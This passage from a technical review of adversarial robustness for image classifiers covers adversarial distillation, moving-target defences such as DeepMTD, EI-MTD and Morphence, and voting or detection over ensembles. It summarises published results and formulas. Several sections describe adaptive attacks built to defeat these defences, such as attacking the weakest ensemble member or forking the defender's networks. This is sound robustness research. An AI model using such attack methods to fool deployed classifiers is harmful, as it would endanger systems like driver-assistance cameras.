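Retraining the teacher contributed very little to robustness. In Lu and colleagues' own breakdown, it raised robust accuracy by 0.19 points and ordinary accuracy by 0.87. Rewarding the student for differing from the clean teacher added another 0.51 points of robust accuracy and 0.23 of ordinary accuracy. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also combines a clean and a robust teacher, but makes the student match their internal features as well as their outputs.

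### When a better teacher gives a worse student

A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates this with two public networks. Their AutoAttack scores are 63.38% and 56.94%, according to *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), and the higher-scoring network is the worse teacher. Its student suffers from *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

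Lee and Chung trace the problem to images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random starts each, and found 5,217 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be justifiably confident about images that the student has no reliable way to classify.

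In their two-class model, the student gives the correct label on an altered image with probability $s$, and the teacher with probability $q$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score is then $s - q$. On an image it can't learn, the student starts at $s = 0.5$. If the teacher is also unsure, with $q = 0.5$, the gradient is zero and training on that image doesn't change the student. If $q = 0.99$, the gradient is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student to become more confident. The student can then do so only by memorising the noise in that particular image, which doesn't help on new images and makes the student easier to attack.

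A good teacher for a small student makes uncertain predictions on the images the student can't learn. Lee and Chung find that this uncertainty strongly predicts the student's robustness. An operator who switches to a more robust teacher could therefore make the next student worse.

### Networks that train together

PeerAiD, which Jung, Jang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, replaces the ready-made teacher with a *peer* that trains alongside the student. The peer learns to correctly classify adversarial examples made to fool the student, while the student learns to match the peer. This addresses the problem Lu and colleagues noticed with fixed teachers, since the peer keeps adapting to the student's current weaknesses. But a peer trained only on attacks aimed at the student won't necessarily resist attacks aimed at itself, so it might make a poor second voter.

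In Li and colleagues' comparison, PeerAiD's student reaches 50.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.21 points above standard adversarial training but below RSLAD and AdaAD, which use fixed teachers. It does relatively better on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where its 27.97% is about the same as the best older method's accuracy. These results come from a competitor's re-runs, so they may not show PeerAiD at its best.

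A teacher can also come from the student's own past. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, keep a running average of the student's weights and use the averaged network as the teacher. After each training step,

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_T + (1-\eta)\,\theta_S$$

with $\eta = 0.999$, so the teacher reflects roughly the last thousand steps, or two and a half passes through CIFAR-10. From halfway through training, the student's loss includes a penalty for any difference between its output on the altered image and the teacher's output on the original. The network they deploy at the end is the averaged teacher.

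On a ResNet-18, this raised the AutoAttack score from 46.96% to 50.75% with standard adversarial training, and from 49.57% to 51.16% with TRADES. With standard adversarial training, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 42 points to 17. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, though. When Zhang and colleagues used the student itself as the teacher, without averaging, the gap shrank by almost as much and robust accuracy was about the same.

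In CIARD, PeerAiD and weight averaging, networks change in response to one another only during training. The operator then deploys one fixed network, so the gains in these experiments come from better training and are not evidence that changing a student after deployment would help. Weight averaging might even be a poor way to update a deployed network, because each version would closely resemble the one before and an attacker's old copy would stay useful for longer.

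## Which systems keep renewing their students, and what did their authors find?

Three published systems come close to a design in which a changing student votes alongside a fixed teacher, but each lacks part of it. DeepMTD is the closest. It keeps training new networks after deployment and combines their outputs by vote, but those networks learn from ordinary labels rather than from a teacher, and the fixed network they are derived from does not vote. EI-MTD distils its students from a robust teacher, but it never retrains them, and the teacher does not answer queries. Morphence regularly replaces all its students, but it takes each answer from a single student rather than a vote.

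A good reason to keep a fixed network out of the vote is that attackers may obtain it and use it to build adversarial examples. DeepMTD assumes that they will, and in its tests every adversarial example built on the fixed network fooled that network. Losing one vote in twenty hardly matters, but when only one teacher and one student vote, it is half the total.

### DeepMTD: new networks while the car charges

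DeepMTD, originally called fMTD, began as a defence for the cameras in driver-assistance systems. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) start from the observation that manufacturers install the same network in every car and don't change it until the next software update, so an attacker who extracts it from one car can attack all the others.

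The remedy is to have each car make its own networks, called *forks*. Song, Yan and Tan (2021), in *DeepMTD*, give the full procedure:

1. Copy the factory network and add random noise to every weight. For a weight matrix $M$, the noise is uniform between $w\cdot\min(M)$ and $w\cdot\max(M)$, where $w$ sets its strength and is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. Retrain the copy on the original training data until its accuracy on held-out images has stopped rising for five passes, and keep the best version.
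3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are enough forks, 20 by default.
4. Run each input through the forks. If they don't all agree, flag the input as a possible attack. (The operator can relax this and require, say, 60% agreement.)
5. Output the most common label. If a person is available, ask that person to label the flagged inputs instead.

Because it starts from a noisy copy, a CIFAR-10 fork needs only 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 44 for a network trained from scratch. Making 20 forks for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer, and Song and colleagues suggest that an electric car could do this while it charges at night. Their networks are small and their images only 32 by 32 pixels, so a real camera system would need longer.

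They assume that the attacker has the factory network and the training data but not the forks, because anyone who could read the forks from a car could simply take over its vision system. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the secret is the random noise in the weights and in the retraining.

The main tests use one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label rather than any change within a fixed size limit. Song and colleagues built the examples on the factory network, so the attacks were not adapted to the defence. On one newly trained network, 6.72% of the examples succeeded for MNIST, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 and 7.17% for GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes.

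They then tried 20 new networks at once. The networks disagreed on the label for 51% of the adversarial examples, which would have raised the alarm. All 20 networks labelled 99.5% of the rest correctly, so nearly all the attacks that disagreement missed had failed anyway.

When forks replaced the networks trained from scratch, the vote gave the correct label for 98% of the adversarial examples on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, although GTSRB needed stronger noise ($w = 0.5$). The forks did worse on MNIST, where the attack had made larger changes, but networks trained from scratch defeated nearly all the attacks there.

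Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same or rose slightly, but the defence produced false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting flagged more than 20% of ordinary images, and requiring only 60% agreement reduced this to between 5% and 10%. For road signs, a false-alarm rate of 4% means asking the driver about one sign in 25.

The 98% comes from an easy test. The smallest change that fools the factory network barely crosses its decision boundary, so it is the change least likely to cross another network's. Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more often. An attacker who knew about the forks would make changes that go well past the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner did against defensive distillation.

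### An attacker with forks of their own

To their credit, Song and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. The attacker takes the factory network and the training data, makes 20 forks by the same procedure, and looks for a change that fools them together. Since the vote itself has no useful gradient, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\sum_{k=1}^{20} L_k(x+\delta)$$

where $L_k$ drops to zero once fork $k$ gives the label the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the size of the change against its effect.

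These examples transferred far better, fooling a new network 38% of the time on MNIST, 52% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on GTSRB. For road signs, with a person labelling the flagged images and a false-alarm rate of about 2%, DeepMTD defeated 72% of attacks, down from 98.9%.

The test used only 100 images from each dataset. Under the strictest rule, six of the 100 altered road signs raised no alarm. Judging by the published percentages, five of those six made all 20 forks agree on a wrong label, though the attacker had never seen those forks. The forks clearly did not make their mistakes independently, so their agreement is not good evidence that an input is safe.

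Even 72% probably overstates the defence's strength. The attacker's examples fooled the attacker's own 20 forks only 50% to 57% of the time, a low rate for someone with all the weights. Each $L_k$ stops falling once its fork is fooled, so the search gains nothing by pushing further, and many of the resulting examples barely win a majority. A stronger attack of the same kind might do considerably better.

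Song and colleagues reply that the defender can train the new networks from scratch, which raised the road-sign figure to 99% at a false-alarm rate of 4%. This takes up to four times as much training. An attacker can train from scratch too, probably on much better hardware than a car has.

A simpler attack adds the same change to every image. It fooled the road-sign network 38% of the time. DeepMTD reduced this to 5%, but only while raising false alarms on 11% of ordinary images.

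Running 20 networks on every camera image also takes a lot of computation. Song and colleagues therefore start with three randomly chosen forks and add others one at a time until enough of them agree. Under the strictest rule, an ordinary road sign needs 4.1 forks on average and an adversarial one needs 13.4. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, this approach lowers the rate of successful defence by about two percentage points, because the process stops at once if an example fools the first three forks in the same way.

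### EI-MTD: six different students, one at a time

DeepMTD relies on random noise to make its networks different. EI-MTD trains its students to differ. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, had in mind small devices such as surveillance cameras, which can't run a large robust network. Their method has four steps:

1. In a data centre, adversarially train a large teacher on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.
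2. Train six small students together on the teacher's output probabilities, with a penalty for being alike.
3. Put each student on a separate device.
4. For each query, have a scheduler draw one student at random and return its answer.

The students minimise a joint loss,

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau^2 J_i \;+\; \lambda \max_{a\neq b}\,\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

where $K$ is the number of students and $J_i$ measures how far student $i$'s outputs are from the teacher's at temperature $\tau$. The second term concerns the gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ that an attacker would follow against students $a$ and $b$. When their cosine is close to 1, a change that hurts one student probably hurts the other. The penalty falls on the most similar pair, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (In practice, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum.)

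Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased accuracy under transferred projected-gradient attacks from 27.34% to 55.68%. This suggests that a designer can directly reduce the weaknesses that students share.

The schedule comes from game theory. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other, whose type is uncertain, then responds. Here, the defender first fixes the probability of using each student. The other player is either an ordinary user with an unaltered photograph or an attacker, who has five substitute models and picks the one that works best. These are some of the accuracies that Qian and colleagues measured under projected gradient descent:

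| Student that answers | Examples built on MobileNetV2 | Built on ShuffleNetV2 | Built on SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 25.92% | 53.43% | 51.66% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 50.22% | 18.62% | 54.02% |
| SqueezeNet | 40.54% | 42.19% | 28.81% |

The attack does the most damage when the substitute has the same architecture as the student. If the defender always used the same student, the attacker would find the matching substitute by trial and error. Switching students at random prevents any one substitute from matching every time.

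When every query is an attack, the scheduler chooses among the six students with probabilities from 9% to 31%. Applying these probabilities to the full results for projected gradient descent gives an accuracy of about 41% against the attacker's best substitute. The best single student would fall to about 31% against its own worst case, so switching gains roughly ten points. Switching is slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs, at about 65.1% compared with 68.93% for the most accurate student.

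Some of the paper's claims go beyond its results. It reports that EI-MTD's accuracy is about 15% higher than any single student's, whatever share of the queries are attacks. If this means percentage points, it can't be true when attacks are rare, because a random mixture of students can't beat the best student on unaltered photographs. If one query in ten is an attack, the overall gain over that student can't exceed ten points, even if EI-MTD defeats every attack.

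According to the introduction, EI-MTD also stops 80% of attacks by M-DI²-FGSM, a gradient attack that randomly resizes the image at each step so that the result transfers better to other models. In the results section, however, 58.91% of those attacks succeed, compared with 71.26% against a fixed MobileNetV2.

Qian and colleagues argue that switching prevents the attacker from finding the best substitute. But an attacker who keeps querying can still learn each substitute's average success rate across the students and then use the best one. Their game includes an attacker of this kind, who knows the probabilities. It leaves out an attacker who builds one example against several substitutes at once, as Ge and colleagues recommend. That would be the natural way to attack six students of known architecture.

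EI-MTD has no procedure for retraining its six students after deployment, so an attacker who obtains them all has them permanently. Its tests use only black-box attacks.

### Morphence: retiring the whole pool

Morphence does replace its students, and it also makes some of them robust. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, begin with an ordinary, undefended base network and make a pool of ten students from it:

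1. Copy the base network and add random noise to its weights.
2. Retrain each copy on its own altered version of the training set, with the images shifted or rotated differently. If accuracy doesn't recover, start again with less noise.
3. Adversarially train some of the students, five of the ten on MNIST and eight or nine on CIFAR-10. The others stay undefended, to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.
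4. Run each query through all ten and return the answer of the most confident student.
5. After a set number of queries, discard the whole pool and bring in another one made in advance.

Amich and Eshete call the copies students, but no teacher's outputs are involved in their training.

Step 4 is risky because it relies on ordinary students being most confident on ordinary images, and robust ones on adversarial images. Devvrit and colleagues found, when they added up raw scores, that confidence is a poor guide under attack. Under step 4, an attacker needs to fool only one student, provided that student becomes more confident than the other nine.

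These are the CIFAR-10 results with nine robust students:

| Attack | Undefended network | One adversarially trained network | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 19.98% | 36.62% | 38.78% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.25% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
| SPSA, a query attack | 38.96% | 59.08% | 62.83% |
| Fast gradient sign method on a substitute | 16.95% | 39.26% | 40.81% |
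| Carlini and Wagner's attack on a substitute | 51.36% | 54.72% | 55.03% |

The most impressive result is 40.91% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reduces the adversarially trained network's accuracy to almost zero. On MNIST, the accuracies are 97.75% and 0%. But for this attack and the fast gradient sign method, Amich and Eshete gave the attacker only the base network, which answers no queries. They call these attacks white-box, but by this report's definition they are black-box attacks that ignored the defence. The attack on the adversarially trained network almost certainly used that network's own gradients, since adversarial examples made on a different network rarely succeed 99% of the time.

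Another experiment supports this reading. A pool of four students with no adversarial training kept about 91% accuracy on MNIST and 42% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. An undefended network isn't robust, so the examples must have transferred badly.

In the other rows, Morphence beats the adversarially trained network by 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points. Its gain on unaltered images is larger, at just over seven points, and is arguably the better reason to use it. The attacks could change any pixel value by up to 0.3. If the values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is nearly ten times the standard budget of 8/255, so the figures aren't comparable with RobustBench scores.

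### What replacing the pool achieved

Amich and Eshete also measured how often old adversarial examples stop working when the pool is replaced. They attacked the first pool with SPSA, which makes many small changes to an input and uses the model's answers to guide its search. They then tried the successful examples on the next four pools. About 87% failed on MNIST, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10, so most of the CIFAR-10 examples still worked after the replacement.

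The share of old examples that still work, $\sigma$, is 0.13 for handwritten digits and 0.79 for small colour photographs. The second figure is more relevant to real use, and it is discouraging. However, it covers only the replay of finished examples, and an attack still under way when the pool changes might lose more.

The students closely resemble one another because they share a base network. When Amich and Eshete retrained CIFAR-10 students on the same data, an example made with the fast gradient sign method on one student also fooled another 95% of the time. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced this rate to 86%. For examples made with the SPSA attack, the rate fell from 84% to 78%.

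DeepMTD more or less adds noise and then retrains on the same data, yet Song and colleagues found that only 17.3% of adversarial CIFAR-10 examples also fooled a new network. The two numbers come from different attacks, and the new network in their test was trained independently. Still, students will look very different if a designer measures transfer with the smallest possible changes to the images, and nearly the same if the changes are larger.

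Mixing adversarially trained students with ordinary ones reduced transfer further. In pools of four CIFAR-10 students, transfer was lowest when three were adversarially trained and higher when all four were.

How often the operator can replace the pool depends on how long a new one takes to make. If this takes time $T_n$, each query takes $T_q$, and $K$ pools are in stock, Amich and Eshete set the number of queries per pool to about

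$$Q = \frac{T_n}{K\,T_q}$$

Suppose a pool takes an hour to make, queries arrive back to back at 10 milliseconds each, and five pools are in stock. Each pool must then last 72,000 queries, or 360,000 once only one pool is left. A Square Attack limited to 5,000 queries would fit well within the life of one pool. Amich and Eshete replaced the pool every 1,000 queries in their experiments, but they had made all five pools beforehand. A busy service could keep up that pace only with far more computing power for training than for answering queries.

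### Deciding what kind of input has arrived

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) keeps renewing its students but changes how the system chooses among them. A separate detector, trained without labels, measures how far each input lies from the training data. The system sends inputs beyond a threshold to the adversarially trained students and the rest to the undefended ones. It returns the prediction of the most confident student in the chosen group.

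They set the threshold at a percentile of the distances for ordinary images. At the 90th percentile, for instance, about one ordinary image in ten goes to the robust students, where the only risk is a less accurate classification.

An attacker who gets past the detector is a bigger threat than under the old rule, because the input then reaches only undefended students. The obvious adaptive attack is to find a single change to the input that fools both the detector and one of those students. Amich and colleagues report that the new system outperforms the original, but the three gradient attacks in their tests again had access only to the base network. The results therefore give little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who targets the detector.

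DeepMTD updates when the computer is idle and Morphence updates after a certain number of queries, whereas *Continual Adversarial Defense* updates itself from newly collected attacks. Each of its updates therefore responds to a weakness that someone has exploited. However, an attack has to be noticed and collected before the defence can learn from it, and attackers supply part of the training data.

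### The systems side by side

| | DeepMTD | EI-MTD | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All 20 forks | Which of six students answers | All ten students |
| How often | After a factory release, or whenever the device is idle | Every query, but the students themselves stay fixed | Every 1,000 queries in the tests |
| How outputs combine | Majority vote, with an alarm on disagreement | No combination; one student answers | The most confident student answers |
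| Training cost | About 45 minutes for 20 small road-sign networks | One large teacher and six students, once | Ten networks per pool, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Networks run per query | Up to 20, or about four on ordinary images with early stopping | One | Ten |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | Same or slightly higher, with frequent false alarms on CIFAR-10 | Up to about four points below the best student | About one point lower or higher on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of robust students |

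Their results under attack depend heavily on what the attacker was allowed to do. The rows below use different images and different limits on the changes, so they can't rank the systems:

| Test | What the attacker worked from | Did the attack take account of the defence? | Attacked inputs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD, road signs, with human help | The factory network | No | 98.9% |
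| DeepMTD, road signs, with human help | 20 forks of the attacker's own | Yes | 72% |
| EI-MTD, ImageNet, M-DI²-FGSM | The best of five substitutes | Partly; one substitute at a time | 41.09% |
| Morphence, CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack | The base network | No | 40.91% |
| Morphence, CIFAR-10, SPSA | Queries to the running system | No; a standard query attack | 62.83% |

Only one row describes an attack designed around the whole defence, and there the error rate rose from about 1% to 28%.

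DeepMTD and Morphence both create every new network from the same base, so even with frequent renewal, later generations don't move steadily further from the first. An attacker can make many copies from that base, find input changes that fool most of them, and expect those changes to keep working for as long as the base stays in use. A student that kept learning from its own latest version could in principle drift further away, but none of these experiments tests whether it could do so without losing accuracy.

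## How does output voting combine predictions, and when can it help?

DeepMTD counts votes, while Morphence trusts its most confident student. The choice matters because it sets what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose $M$ networks classify an input $x$. Network $i$ gives class $c$ a raw score $z_{i,c}$ and a probability $p_{i,c}$, and its own answer $F_i(x)$ is the class with the highest score. A *majority vote* counts only the answers:

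$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[F_i(x)=c]$$

*Averaging* also takes account of how strongly each network favours its answer:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_{i,c}$$

or the same with $p_{i,c}$ in place of $z_{i,c}$. *Agreement with abstention* returns a label only if enough of the networks choose it, and otherwise refuses to answer.

The rules can give different answers to the same input. In this example with three networks and two classes, each network's *margin* is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's. In the first case below, an attacker has fooled one network by a wide margin and left the others alone. In the second, the attacker has narrowly fooled two networks.

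| Rule | Margins +1, +1, −5 | Margins −0.1, −0.1, +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Correct, 2 to 1 | Wrong, 2 to 1 |
| Average of raw scores | Wrong (−1) | Correct (+1.6) |
| Average of probabilities | Wrong (49.0% for the correct class) | Correct (64.8%) |
| Unanimity or refusal | Refuses | Refuses |

Converting scores to probabilities limits one network's influence on the result, but not enough in the first case. A network that is certain of a wrong answer still outweighs the other two whenever their probabilities for the correct class average less than 75%. The second case favours averaging, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid that case by pushing the input well past the decision boundary.

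### Comparing the rules on distilled students

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, compare several rules on the same networks. They distil five students at temperatures from 2 to 6 and train them on images with random noise, at a different strength for each student. The teachers don't vote. Besides a majority vote, they try two other ways of combining the students:

- A weighted average of probabilities, in which students that did better on held-out images count for more.
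- The *geometric median*, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the students' own. With two classes and an odd number of students, this is simply the middle value, so it always agrees with the majority vote. With more classes it may not.

Their main measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. To get the guarantee, they add random noise to an image many times and run all five students on each noisy copy. If the most common answer has a share of at least $P$ with high confidence, and $P$ is more than half, the answer is safe against any change of Euclidean length up to

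$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $P = 90\%$, for example, $R$ is 0.32. If $P$ is half or less, the system abstains.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Noise and radius | One network | Majority vote | Weighted average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
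| σ = 0.25, R = 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| σ = 0.5, R = 1 | 15% | 24% | 23% | 17% |
| σ = 1, R = 1 | 11% | 17% | 20% | 18% |

Using five networks helps more than the choice of rule does, and no rule is best in every setting. When all the students trained with the same strength of noise, the geometric median did best at small radii, with 51% in the first row's setting. The certified changes are small, though. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of Euclidean length 1.74, and at a radius of 1.75 the best certified accuracy is 10%.

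Sadig and colleagues also ran three of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, aimed at one student at a time. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the weighted average and 96.56% against a single network. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the attacker had the single network's own gradients but never attacked the ensemble's combined output. The system also adds noise to every query, partly to obscure the gradients, which alone can make a standard attack fail.

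### When only a teacher and a student vote

A majority vote between one teacher and one student ties whenever they disagree, so the operator needs a tie-break. If ties go to the teacher, which is the obvious choice, the output is always the teacher's label and the student has no effect. Likewise, the teacher has no effect if ties go to the student.

Tossing a coin doesn't help much either. If the teacher is right on a share $a_T$ of attacked inputs and the student on a share $a_S$, the pair is right whenever both are, and half the time when exactly one is. This gives an accuracy of

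$$\frac{a_T + a_S}{2}$$

which can't exceed the accuracy of the better network. With a teacher at 60% and a student at 50%, for instance, the pair gets 55%.

A third voter breaks the tie, provided it isn't a near copy of one of the other two. It could be a second student, since two students can outvote the teacher. But the teacher never changes, so an attacker who has its weights can reliably fool it and needs to fool only one of the students with the same change to the input.

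Averaging also avoids ties. When two networks disagree on a two-class problem, the average gives the more confident network's answer, and under attack that network may well be the one that was fooled.

The remaining option is to refuse to answer when the networks disagree. Suppose an attack fools only the teacher on 10% of inputs, only the student on another 10%, and both of them, with the same wrong label, on 20%. Either network alone would be wrong 30% of the time. The pair is wrong 20% of the time, refuses 20% of the time, and is correct 60% of the time, compared with 70% for either network alone. Refusing therefore prevents some errors but also loses some correct answers.

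Refusing to answer when the networks disagree also gives the attacker an easier target. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker has to fool both networks in the same way, but fooling either one is enough to cause a refusal. This may not matter at a door where a guard can check the person's face instead, but a car still has to decide whether to stop when its system refuses to classify a stop sign.

With many voters, a system can abstain on close votes and still answer the rest. *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (Liang and Samavi, 2020) trains 50 networks at temperatures from 10 to 500 and runs a statistical test on the top two vote counts. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split, the system refuses to answer or gives a warning. At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test on 50 votes accepts a 33–17 split but not 32–18. The rule doesn't suit small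 ensembles, because even a 5–0 vote fails the test (a fair coin gives five identical results 6.25% of the time).

### How much can a vote reduce errors?

Suppose three voters are each wrong on 30% of attacked inputs, and that voters who are wrong choose the same wrong class. If their errors are independent, the vote fails when at least two of them are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

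If three networks are each wrong 30% of the time and always fail together, their majority vote is also wrong 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the vote is wrong 21.6% of the time. Real networks fall somewhere in between. For example, if the three are all right or all wrong together on half the inputs and fail independently on the other half, with each network's error rate still 30% on both halves, the vote is wrong 25.8% of the time, the average of the two figures.

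| Number of voters | Independent errors | Half shared | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 23.2% | 30% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Shared errors therefore set a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot lower. Voting also increases the error rate when independent voters are usually wrong. If three such voters are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. This is why voting can't protect undefended networks from an attack that fools nearly all of them.

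It is pessimistic to assume that wrong voters choose the same class. With ten classes, two fooled networks may pick different labels, which leaves a three-way tie with the correct label. But an attacker can aim for a single wrong label.

Liang and Samavi's argument for voting assumes that the networks fail independently. This might be reasonable for blurred or badly lit photographs, since nobody chose those flaws to fool the networks. But an attacker can search for a change to the image that makes several networks fail at once. If DeepMTD's 20 forks had failed independently at the 51% rate that Song and colleagues measured for road signs, all of them would have failed together about once in 700,000 attempts. They apparently did so on five signs in 100. Networks trained on similar data may also share weaknesses before anyone attacks them.

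Liang and Samavi test attacks on several networks at once by making a separate adversarial example for each network in a chosen group, then superimposing the changes. This is cruder than searching for one change that fools the whole group, because changes made separately can partly cancel out.

Majority voting also discards correct answers whenever the networks that give them are in the minority, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Synergy-of-Experts* (NeurIPS 2022). A system that always picked a correct network when there was one would fail only when all three were wrong. If each network errs independently 30% of the time, that system would fail 2.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% for majority voting.

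Cui and colleagues train each network to also estimate the probability it assigns to the correct label, and the system returns the answer of the network with the highest estimate. They prove that choosing the best network is at least as accurate as voting, but they assume a perfect choice, which requires knowing the correct label. An attacker can try to fool a network and also raise its estimate so that it is selected. Cui and colleagues anticipate part of this by training on attacks that always target the currently selected network.

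### Voting over robust networks

The best evidence for voting comes from networks that were already robust. Devvrit and colleagues found that a vote among three such networks beat the sum of their scores. They had first added up the scores of three copies of one kind of network, trained from different random starts. This raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 56.4% for TRADES, and from 54.86% to 55.7% for MART, another variant of adversarial training. They suspected that the copies were too alike.

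To check this, they attacked the two networks in each pair separately and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes to each image. The average was 0.485 for two TRADES networks, 0.365 for TRADES and MART, and 0.2 for TRADES and standard adversarial training. Different training methods therefore seem to produce more varied weaknesses than different random starts.

A majority vote has no useful gradient, so Devvrit and colleagues also had to work out how to attack it. The existing method was to attack the sum of the raw scores and hope that the result fooled the vote. They added three others:

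- Attack the weakest network. At each step, find the networks that still give the correct label, pick the one that is least sure of it, and take a small step against that one. Check the vote and repeat.
- Add up the networks' attack losses, instead of their scores, and follow the gradient of the total.
- Attack every possible majority. With three networks, this means attacking each of the three pairs in turn and ignoring the third network.

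Attacking the weakest network did the most damage when they combined it with AutoAttack's gradient methods:

| Networks in the vote | AutoAttack on the summed scores | AutoAttack on the weakest network |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one standard adversarial training | 64.95% | 56.03% |
| TRADES, MART, standard adversarial training | 65.22% | 57.32% |

Using only the older attack would have overestimated the last system's robust accuracy by about eight points. Replacing a TRADES network with one that had standard adversarial training also improved the vote. The replacement is less robust, with a robust accuracy of only 46.94%, but its mistakes are different enough to make up for that.

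The last system was wrong 42.68% of the time, 2.46 points less than its best member, MART. Independent errors don't explain this gain, because if the three networks failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would be wrong about 47% of the time, more often than MART alone. The individual rates come from separate attacks, each of which could use whatever change worked best against one network. An attack on the vote has to find a single change that fools two networks at once, and for some images it couldn't find one.

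Devvrit and colleagues then looked for the best three networks out of seven. Attacking all 35 possible trios properly is slow, so they divided about 4,500 images among the seven networks, made adversarial examples against each network separately, and scored each trio by how many examples at least two of its members classified correctly. The scores matched the trios' true ranking only moderately well (a rank correlation of about 0.5), but the best trio was among the top three in every run.

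That trio reached 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member, a gain of 2.24 points. The best trio from the other six networks reached 59.2%, 4.34 points above the best single network of those six. Voting therefore helped most when no member was much stronger than the rest.

These figures are probably a little high. Devvrit and colleagues report each attack's result separately, instead of counting only the images that survived every attack. They also left out two of AutoAttack's four methods to save time, although those two found only one extra adversarial example in a sample of 1,000 images. The results include no attacks run by other researchers, and later attackers have broken other voting defences that looked sound in their designers' tests. The gain also requires three times as much computation per query, and better training has since improved single networks much more, with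 the best reaching 73.71% on RobustBench.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between networks can also serve as a warning that someone has altered the input, even if the system still needs another way to find the correct label. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained for this purpose. Their loss is

$$J = J_e + \lambda J_a$$

where $J_e$ is the usual classification error on ordinary images and $J_a$ measures how much the networks agree on randomly altered ones. Minimising both makes the networks agree on ordinary images and disagree on altered ones. The system rejects an input when disagreement is too high. But random changes are much easier to produce than adversarial ones, and an attacker can look for a change on which the networks still agree.

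A small recent example uses a teacher and its students. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method from *Uninformed Students* (2019) for finding defects in manufactured goods. Ten small students learn to reproduce the internal features of a ResNet-18 teacher on ordinary images only. The teacher is also the classifier that the attacker wants to fool. An attack should change its features in ways the students never learned to copy, so the alarm score adds up two quantities, after putting them on a common scale:

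$$e = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\|S_n - T\|^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\|S_n - \bar S\|^2$$

Here $T$ denotes the teacher's features, $S_n$ denotes student $n$'s features, and $\bar S$ denotes the average of the students' features. The first quantity is high when the students' features don't match the teacher's, and the second is high when they differ from one another.

The students' architecture is deliberately different from the teacher's, because a student that copied the teacher perfectly would also copy its response to an attack, and the attack would go undetected. This conflicts with robust distillation, which trains a student to match its teacher's outputs on altered images. A student that does this well is likely to detect attacks poorly, so an operator may need separate students for robust classification and for detection.

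Rojas first tested attackers who ignored the detector. On MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the detector usually raised an alarm before the changes were large enough to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average score crossed the alarm threshold only at budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, by which point the classifier was already making mistakes.

He then gave the attacker full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. This attack in effect maximises

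$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \alpha A(x+\delta)$$

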